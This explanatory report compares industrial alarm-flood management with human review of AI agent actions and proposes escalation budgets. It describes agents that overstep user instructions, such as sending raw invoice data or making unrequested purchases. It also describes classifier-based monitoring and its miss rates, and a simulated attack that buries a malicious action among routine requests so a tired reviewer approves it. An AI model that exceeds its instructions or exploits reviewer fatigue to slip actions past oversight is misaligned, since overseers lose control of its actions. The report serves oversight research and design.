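The test may have understated the value of fewer alarms, because the researchers had told operators to expect both a compressor trip and a faulty valve, and in a real upset nobody tells them to look for a second fault. The operators had also used safe park at their plant for years, while cutting the alarms to five was new to them.

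The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment supports the same conclusion. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials on a full simulator in Norway. The researchers compared no alarm reduction with logic that removed about 50 or 75 percent of the alarms. Every crew handled the disturbances effectively, and the degree of reduction made little difference to their performance. The researchers attribute this to alarm systems that were well designed in every condition, and to operators' ability to find the same information elsewhere.

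The crews nonetheless preferred the largest reduction, and could not name any important information that it had removed. They wanted suppressed alarms on a separate list that they could check when they chose. The alternative, a second screen that always showed the less important alarms, seemed distracting to them.

The two experiments involved only 23 operators in total, so a modest improvement in performance could have gone undetected. On this evidence, a plant has good reason to suppress alarms to reduce its operators' workload, but if it also wants faster recovery, it should automate the recovery as well.

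### Software that diagnoses a flood

Suppression logic handles only the trips that engineers have anticipated, so researchers have tried to develop software that infers the cause of a flood from its alarms.

One approach is to compare the current flood with past ones. Software lines up the current sequence of alarms with each past sequence, adding points for matches and subtracting points for gaps. If the best match is a flood that began with a blocked filter, the operator can check the filter first. This method can't identify a fault that the plant has never had, and it only works if someone recorded the cause of each earlier flood.

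Another approach is to look for causes in the measurements themselves. Transfer entropy is a statistic that measures how much the past of one signal improves a prediction of another, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. If inlet pressure helps predict outlet flow but not vice versa, the pressure is more likely to be the cause. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work that applied this statistic to a three-day flood and concluded that two main alarms would have been enough.

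*Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris, 2021) treats the fault as a hidden state that produces alarms with certain probabilities. The software learns these probabilities from simulated faults, then finds the fault that best explains the alarms received so far.

To take a simplified case, suppose that when a pump has failed, the next alarm is low flow with probability 0.5 and low motor current with probability 0.4. For a blocked pipe, the figures are 0.5 and 0.05. After one alarm of each kind, the two explanations compare as follows:

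Pump failure: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Blocked pipe: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

If both faults are equally common, pump failure is now eight times as likely as the other fault. That difference comes entirely from the low-current alarm, because the low-flow alarm is equally likely under either fault. The multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so a model that assumes the fault stays the same depends mostly on which alarms arrive and much less on their order.

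Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris tested their method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used as a benchmark. They report high accuracy, even when the software received only a short part of the alarm sequence. But they assumed that only one fault occurs at a time, which was not true at Milford Haven or in the ethylene experiment. Their test involved no operators. They also note that the root-cause methods in earlier research had not become real-time tools for operators.

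### Language-model agents

Software based on language models can also act on its diagnosis. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a benchmark for such agents. The benchmark simulates an acetone plant with 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions in 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults.

A statistical monitor starts the agent after three abnormal samples in a row. The agent receives the active alarms, recent trends, a ranked list of possible faults and facts about the plant's equipment. It can propose up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed, but can't override the safety functions.

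Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking a proposal before the plant carries it out:

- The system confirms only that the commands are valid.
- The same language model reviews the proposal in a second call.
- A copy of the simulation predicts the next 30 minutes.
- Fixed rules check the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedure.
- The same rules apply, followed by a 30-minute prediction.

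Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and some form of checking beyond the first, it stopped in five to eight, which cut the loss by $209,000 to $265,000. Five stops may be close to the best possible result, because in four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop.

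Checking mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. With that model, the plant stopped 13 times when the system checked only that commands were valid, seven times with the fixed rules, and 15 times when the model reviewed its own proposals. A reviewer that shares the agent's weaknesses can approve its mistakes or reject good proposals. If it rejects every attempt, the plant gets no new action and, in most of these scenarios, stops.

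These results come entirely from simulation, without human operators. The simulated plant also paused while the agent was deciding, so slow answers had no consequences. The 30-minute predictions came from an exact copy of the plant, which no real site has. The benchmark has only 22 alarms, so it doesn't test how an agent would cope with the hundreds in a severe flood. However, all four models are small, and stronger ones might do better.

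The Torino experiment is the closest test with people, because one of its groups had an AI system that suggested what to do during a flood. The two statistical models gave conflicting results on whether that group did better than the group with the same screens but no AI. The volunteers were mostly students, and the decision to act was always theirs.

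## How often AI agents ask people, and how reviewers cope

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Developers usually let the agent take low-risk actions, such as reading a file, without asking. Before a riskier action, such as deleting files or sending a message, the agent pauses until a person approves or rejects the action. OpenAI documents two controls for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, including where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy determines when it must ask a person.

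### What happens when people approve each action

Most published figures on escalations come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. The share of sessions run with full automatic approval, where the agent never asked permission, was about 20 percent among people who had used it fewer than 50 times and over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions.

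Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks this is because new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but not every interruption is a sign of careful watching. About 32 percent were to add missing information or correct the agent, and 17 percent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

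Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops, clarified a vague request in 13 percent, and sought approval or confirmation for an action in only 11 percent, so a count of approval requests leaves out most of its stops. Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking them against the conversations.

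Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave an approval rate of 93 percent and said that people who click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. The higher rejection rate for plans fits that explanation, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

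Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The drillers at Pryor Trust may have switched off their alarms for a similar reason.

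In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Outside coding, developers often limit how far an agent can go by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That percentage is a share of systems, so it doesn't measure how many requests each person had to answer.

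### What happens when software reviews first

In 2026, several companies put a second model, often called a classifier, between the agent and the person to review risky actions before they run. If the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason, and the agent can try a safer method. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

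Automatic review can greatly reduce the number of escalations. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, while the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Automatic review approved 713 of the 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask a person about three. In this snapshot, the user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, though the ratio depends on the sandbox settings and the kind of work.

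Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, counts interruptions differently, by chat. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that about 7 percent of chats under automatic review have at least one interruption. A chat with ten interruptions counts the same as a chat with one. The review classifier checks only a small share of actions and blocks about 4 percent of those. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40 percent of actions blocked, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 7 percent, which is a share of chats.

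None of these companies reports how many escalations one person receives in a given time, which is what the alarm standards measure. At Cursor's rate, someone who runs 40 typical chats a day would see interruptions in about three of them, but those three might contain three escalations in total or 30.

The figures also don't measure whether reviewers decide well. Suppose a reviewer approves 97 percent of 1,000 prompts, ten of which are dangerous. The 30 rejected prompts could include all ten dangerous ones or none. To find out how well people review, researchers have to include actions they already know should be approved or rejected.

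### Catching a dangerous command

In an experiment published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code on a coding project, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. They rejected about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

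Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People might do better if they saw only the few prompts a classifier couldn't settle, but this experiment didn't test that.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop from 17 to 5 percent, because people who get through 50 prompts in a session may be those who click fastest. Still, the catch rate was low even at the start. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside programmer commenting on the study,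 agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the classifier would still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

### Giving reviewers better evidence

Some dangerous actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to reject it.

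Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 27 |
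| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Details, original instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising the same information around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

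Better decisions took about twice as long. In ten minutes, a reviewer can make about 37 decisions at 16 seconds each, or about 18 at 33 seconds each. At the slower pace, one person would have needed more than six and a half hours to review the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot.

These volunteers rejected 45 percent of unsafe actions even with the shortest description, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks differed, but the frequency of unsafe actions probably matters too. Half of the decisions Hossain's volunteers faced involved an unsafe action, while Anthropic's testers saw only one such action in a whole session. If frequency does matter, the volunteers' results overstate how alert reviewers would be at work, where nearly every request is safe.

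### Fewer prompts did not make people stricter

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people protect themselves better when they receive fewer prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

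The first group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
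|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decided every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model decided first | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules decided first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The model in the second group sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. A system can therefore escalate exactly the right actions and still depend on the person's decision. The group with rules chose "ask" 81 percent of the time, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

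Approving a prompt in this experiment wasn't always a mistake. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a step nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The experiment, with at most 18 prompts in a few minutes, was too short to show whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue, but it does show that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people examine the rest more strictly.

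### Checking finished work

Reviewers often have to judge completed work as well as single actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

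Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the review. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code.

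Seeing an obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are too small to show how quickly the effect fades. Participants' detection rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they saw their first results, though practice could explain some of that.

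Less is known about how people review agents in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research in real settings is only beginning and that most controlled studies use artificial tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on the risk they see, their trust in it, how much time they have and how tired they are.

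### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, escalating more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to estimate when this happens. Software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then declines:

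Reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

Reliability here is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, it stays at 1 through the 25th review, then drops by 0.02 with each further review. It is 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

A dangerous action can get through because the software never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Each additional routine request also pushes the requests behind it further down the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable. Turan calculated the best balance for three capacities:

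| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The calculation uses 125 actions, of which 83 count as dangerous. With a capacity of 25, escalating all 125 leaves the reviewer at the floor for the last 61, and about 47 dangerous actions get through. Escalating 64 percent gives the reviewer 80 actions, only the last 16 of them at the floor, and about 35 dangerous actions get through, including those the software never escalated.

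No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline, and the result that escalating everything is worse than escalating somewhat less depends on that assumption. Turan also labelled the 125 actions alone and deliberately chose many hard cases. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas almost all requests in real use are probably safe, so the best shares of 64 and 72 percent are not settings to copy.

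Even the labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model judge the actions while playing the roles of three reviewers. The most permissive reviewer rated 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious only 45.

Anthropic's experiment gives some support for a decline, since the testers' catch rate fell by about 70 percent between the early prompts and those after the 50th. But it contradicts Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect, because the testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Limiting escalations to prevent fatigue would still leave reviewers like these missing most dangerous commands. They would first need requests that they could judge well when fresh.

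The formula also counts reviews without regard to time, so 50 reviews in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 50 in a week, and breaks have no effect. The nearest human data on load, from the Louisiana experiments, do include time. Operators there kept up with 90 alarms in an hour, while Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have reached the floor well before the hour ended. However, the operators were responding to faults in a simulated pipeline, which is a different task from deciding whether to let an agent act.

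## Setting an escalation budget for an AI agent

A team that runs AI agents can borrow the plants' procedure, from defining what counts as an escalation to checking how well people answer. No published guidance appears to apply the alarm standards' target rates to agents, so this procedure is inferred from the standards and is not established practice. The nearest precedent is *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026), written by an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers. It compares choosing when an agent must ask a person to setting a process tolerance in a factory, but gives no rates.

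### What deserves an escalation

An alarm philosophy starts with a definition of an alarm. A similar definition for agents might be that an escalation is a request for a decision only a person can make, sent while there is still time to make it.

The first half of that definition rules out questions the agent could answer by looking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The agents should find the answers in the company's records if they are there; otherwise, only the person who ordered the work can decide. Permission is a separate matter, since an agent may know how to delete a customer's account and still need someone to authorize it.

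The second half rules out requests that come too late. If an agent's script is overwriting a database, software should stop the script immediately and tell someone afterwards, because asking for approval first is like sounding an alarm as a shutdown begins.

Everything else goes into a log that people can read when they choose. Panigrahi suggests three zones. The agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation of moderately risky ones, and waits for a full review of the rest. He wants the people who run the work to set the boundaries between zones. Software suppliers look for settings that suit many customers, and IT departments care about uptime and security, so neither knows how a needless or missed question affects a particular production line.

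The wording of a request affects how long it takes to answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, requires each escalation to name the outcome at stake, ask a question that someone can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide. "Should I continue?" doesn't meet these requirements. A busy reviewer can accept a recommendation without thinking, so for consequential decisions Jarmak suggests hiding it until the reviewer has made an independent judgement.

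### From minutes per review to a budget

The team next measures how long a review takes, including the time to open the evidence and return to other work. Suppose the average is five minutes and reviewers should spend half of their working time on escalations:

Escalations per hour = (60 × share of time for reviews) ÷ minutes per review = (60 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 6

Six an hour is also the standards' acceptable average for alarms, but only by coincidence. A different review time would give a different budget.

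Suppose one reviewer supervises 20 agents and has 30 minutes an hour for escalations, which take five minutes each. The reviewer can handle six an hour, so each agent can send 0.3 an hour on average, or one every three hours and 20 minutes. If each agent sends one an hour instead, the 20 escalations take 100 minutes to review. The team then needs either four reviewers or a 70 percent cut in escalations, to six an hour. It could also use two reviewers and cut escalations by 40 percent.

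Leaving half of the reviewer's time free also keeps the queue short. If requests arrive at random, each takes exactly five minutes, and the reviewer drops other work to answer them, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 2.5 minutes at six requests an hour and 12.5 minutes at ten. At 12 an hour, the reviewer has no free time and the queue keeps growing.

Measured review times vary widely. Hossain's volunteers took 33 seconds to judge one action when the evidence was organised around its consequence. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who caught a hidden defect in a small programming task spent 10.8 minutes on the task. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work to get an average code change from review to submission. That figure covers the whole process, so it is probably an upper limit on the reviewer's time.

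| What the person reviews | Time for each | Budget per hour, at half of working time | Share for each of 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, with well-organised evidence | 33 seconds | 54 | 2.7 an hour |
| The example above | 5 minutes | 6 | 0.3 an hour |
| A small finished programming task | 10.8 minutes | 2.8 | One every 7 hours |
| An average code change at Google | 60 minutes | 0.5 | One every 40 hours |

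The formula accounts for the time reviewers need but not for their attention. It allows 54 quick decisions an hour, yet Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts. For short reviews, a team should set the budget well below what the formula allows.

Careless reviews also distort the measured review time. Dissanayake's participants averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, which would give a budget of 5.2 escalations an hour instead of 2.8. The budget should be based on the time taken by reviews that caught a known problem.

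The budget should limit the total number of requests a reviewer receives, not the number each agent sends. An agent that is moving a database may need five decisions in one hour while the other 19 need none. A fixed allowance of 0.3 requests an hour per agent would hold up that agent even though the reviewer had time to help. Per-agent allowances also fail when the number of agents grows. If the team adds 20 more agents and every agent sends 0.3 requests an hour, the reviewer receives 12 an hour and has no time for other work.

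### Reviewing escalations by class

A team can't list in advance all the questions an agent might ask, the way a plant can list its alarms, but it can sort the questions already in its log into classes and decide how to handle each class. Suppose 20 agents send 800 escalations in a 40-hour week, and the budget is 240.

| Class | Sent in a week | Decision | Left after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
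| Permission to read files or run tests in a sandbox | 280 | Allow and log | 0 |
| Questions already answered in documents or earlier replies | 160 | Agent searches first | 30 |
| Several agents reporting the same problem | 120 | Merge | 20 |
| Progress reports and "Should I continue?" | 80 | Move to a daily summary | 0 |
| Unclear instructions, or a choice between designs | 100 | Keep | 100 |
| Deleting data, spending money, sending information outside | 60 | Keep, with high priority | 60 |

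The reviewer now receives 210 escalations a week, or about five an hour. The budget allows 30 more, which are useful for testing the reviewer, as described below.

Letting an agent take a class of actions without approval gives it more authority, so the change needs evidence. Jarmak recommends doing this one class at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show whether the agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Jarmak also mentions a practitioner's proposal to stop asking for approval once people approve about 95 percent of requests unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that number.

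A high approval rate is weak evidence that an agent is ready to act alone, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Jarmak therefore also looks at what happened afterwards, such as whether someone had to undo the action, and at what reviewers changed. If a reviewer approves every database query but keeps correcting the dates, the agent isn't ready to run queries alone.

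Even if 300 actions in a class have caused no harm, the true rate of harm could be about 1 percent. That rate may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but not for deleting customers' data. Jarmak accepts that some rare and serious failures would take more observations to assess than a team could ever collect, in which case a person has to keep approving the action.

Software can enforce the rule that agents search first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that checked each question it proposed against a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it. The check lowered the demand on the user's attention by 13 percent in simulated customer-service conversations. It removed 20 percent of the questions rated least valuable, but also 5 percent of those rated most valuable. Blocking a question is a form of suppression, so the team should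 log blocked questions and read a sample of them.

### Ranking requests and merging those with one cause

The team can rank classes as a plant ranks alarms, by the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. The team's rules should set the ranking, because if agents ranked their own requests and marked most of them urgent, the labels would be as little use as those at Milford Haven.

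Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each task separately always gives the best order for a person to answer them. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably fail. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should instead answer B first and let A's agent search, because that agent may find the answer without the person's help.

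In that example, reordering saves only about 4 percent of the total cost. Wang and colleagues' full method, which also sets when agents should search or ask, reduced costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules for asking. Those results come from 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, in which the person's answers were always correct. A team could reasonably start with a simple ranking and let a reviewer override it.

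The same model is a reason not to judge agents only by how seldom they ask. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person may answer while it does that work. In one case, allowing an agent to withdraw a question after finding the answer itself reduced the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 percent. The agent asked sooner because asking no longer meant giving up the search. Withdrawal is still useful, but a team that adds it should check whether it increases or reduces reviewers' work.

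Merging requests matters most when many agents have the same problem. Suppose a login service fails and all 20 agents ask a reviewer what to do. At five minutes each, their requests take 100 minutes to answer, or three hours and 20 minutes if the reviewer spends half of each hour on them. If software detects the shared cause and combines the requests into one that lists the 20 affected agents, a single five-minute decision may be enough.

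Merging has the same weakness as hiding the alarms that follow a trip. "Wait until the service returns" may suit an agent writing documentation but not one that has sent half a batch of payments. The reviewer needs to see what each agent was doing and be able to answer some of them differently.

### A flood of requests in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis ask people for help and wait for a reply, although they are not language-model agents. They produced a flood of requests with a shared cause on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

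Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

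Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that two months later, about 70 remote assistants were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With the same number on duty during the power failure, one request from each of the 829 cars would have meant about 12 per assistant, even if no other city needed help. The ratio alone doesn't show how busy assistants are on a normal day. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions, including Waymo, disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

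The cars stopped as a cautious response to uncertainty, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can itself be a hazard. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure.

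Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, points out that staff might need to free certain cars before the rest could move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Sorting requests by arrival time or by how urgent each one is wouldn't show which car to free first.

Waymo's remedies resemble those in plants. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as having lost power, so that every car has this information and fewer need to ask. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new and was adjusting them to its current scale. A rule for asking that works with a few dozen agents can overwhelm people when there are hundreds, so a team should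 recalculate its budget before adding more agents.

### What an agent does while it waits

Every class of escalation needs a safe way for the agent to wait for a human. Jarmak lists what to decide in advance, including how much stops (one action, the agent's whole task, everything in the same code repository, or every agent), what the system saves, and what the agent may not do in the meantime.

Stopping an agent when it has moved half of a database can be unsafe, like stopping a car in an intersection. An agent should ask before it starts such a step, or have a tested way to finish or undo it before stopping. The "safe park" program similarly brings an ethylene plant to a safe stopping point.

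An approval can also go out of date. Suppose an agent asks at 10 a.m. to delete 40 unused files, and the reviewer approves at noon. If another agent has started using three of them before noon, the deletion is no longer safe. The system should tie each approval to the exact files and versions the reviewer saw, and make the agent ask again if they have changed.

### Reviewer capacity thresholds

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, recommends the closest published counterpart to an escalation budget. Its "reviewer capacity thresholds" set the maximum load each reviewer can sustain in a given period, for each level of risk. If the load exceeds the threshold, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

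They don't suggest any numbers, but their separate limits for each level of risk are better than a single limit on the total number of requests. Thirty minutes of review could cover six decisions at five minutes each, or one high-risk decision at 12 minutes, three medium-risk ones at four minutes each and six low-risk ones at one minute each. The reviewer spends the same time in both cases but handles six requests in the first and ten in the second.

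The threshold in the system that Reid and colleagues describe also takes effect while the reviewer is overloaded, whereas engineers compare a console's alarms with its target afterwards. A team needs both, because slowing the agents down helps the reviewer at the time, while a monthly comparison shows whether the agents escalate too often in general.

Averages hide floods of escalations, just as they hide floods of alarms. A reviewer who receives 48 requests in eight hours is within the budget of six an hour, even if 24 of them arrive in one hour. Those 24 take two hours to review, so someone waits a long time for an answer. The team should therefore also record the busiest hour and the age of the oldest unanswered request. Reid and colleagues list that age among the things to track, along with the time spent on each approval, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and the share of planted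 errors they catch.

Planted errors are requests that the team knows are wrong and has made harmless. If a reviewer receives 20 in a week and rejects 16, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. The team should also count how many safe requests the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

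Reid and colleagues add a way to test reviewers on real past cases. Someone first judges each case with plenty of time and information, and the team then compares that judgement with what reviewers decide at their normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how many problems reviewers miss because of their workload.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases AI systems would have to send to people to reach a required level of reliability. When the assumed accuracy of the reviewers fell from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent. A team that overestimates its reviewers' accuracy will plan for too few reviews. If it then sends them more cases to make up for their mistakes, the extra load may make them even less accurate, as in Turan's model of a reviewer who tires.

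Reviewers also need practice. Jarmak cites Bainbridge's 1983 paper on process control, which described how automation removes the routine work that keeps people ready for rare failures. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people even when an agent could make them. Those decisions use part of the budget but may keep reviewers able to recognise an abnormal request.

### A target or a quota

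A quota would stop an agent from asking questions once it had used up its allowance. The agent would then have to go ahead without an answer or abandon the task, whatever was at stake. Like a cap on alarms, a quota would select questions by when they occur. For example, an agent might use its three permitted questions on routine invoices and then notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, when a fourth question may be the only one that would prevent a fraud.

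The case for a hard limit is that softer methods often fail. Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost to the user's attention by only 16 percent. That cost counts every question once and adds up to two further units if the question is hard to read or not worth asking. Fixed limits did much more:

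| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Loss in task score, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

With a limit of three questions, the models lost a fifth of what they gained by asking. The questions they gave up had improved the score only about half as much per unit of human attention as the average question. Some models were bad at asking. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

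A single limit would therefore suit some models better than others. At the value that Zhang and colleagues placed on a user's attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. On research tasks, where the user held more of the missing information, limits reduced the demand on the user's attention by only about 16 percent and were not worthwhile at that value.

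This evidence supports limits on optional questions but not on permission requests, because Zhang and colleagues exempted the confirmations that their customer-service rules required. An agent that reached its limit went on without asking, which might lead it to order the wrong size of shirt. If an agent reached its limit and deleted a database without asking, it would be taking the action that the permission request was meant to control.

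Security is another reason to limit escalations. In a simulation by Turan, an attacker hid one malicious action among many routine requests so that the reviewer would be too tired to notice it. When the system escalated most routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. An escalation budget would have to be enforced to prevent this.

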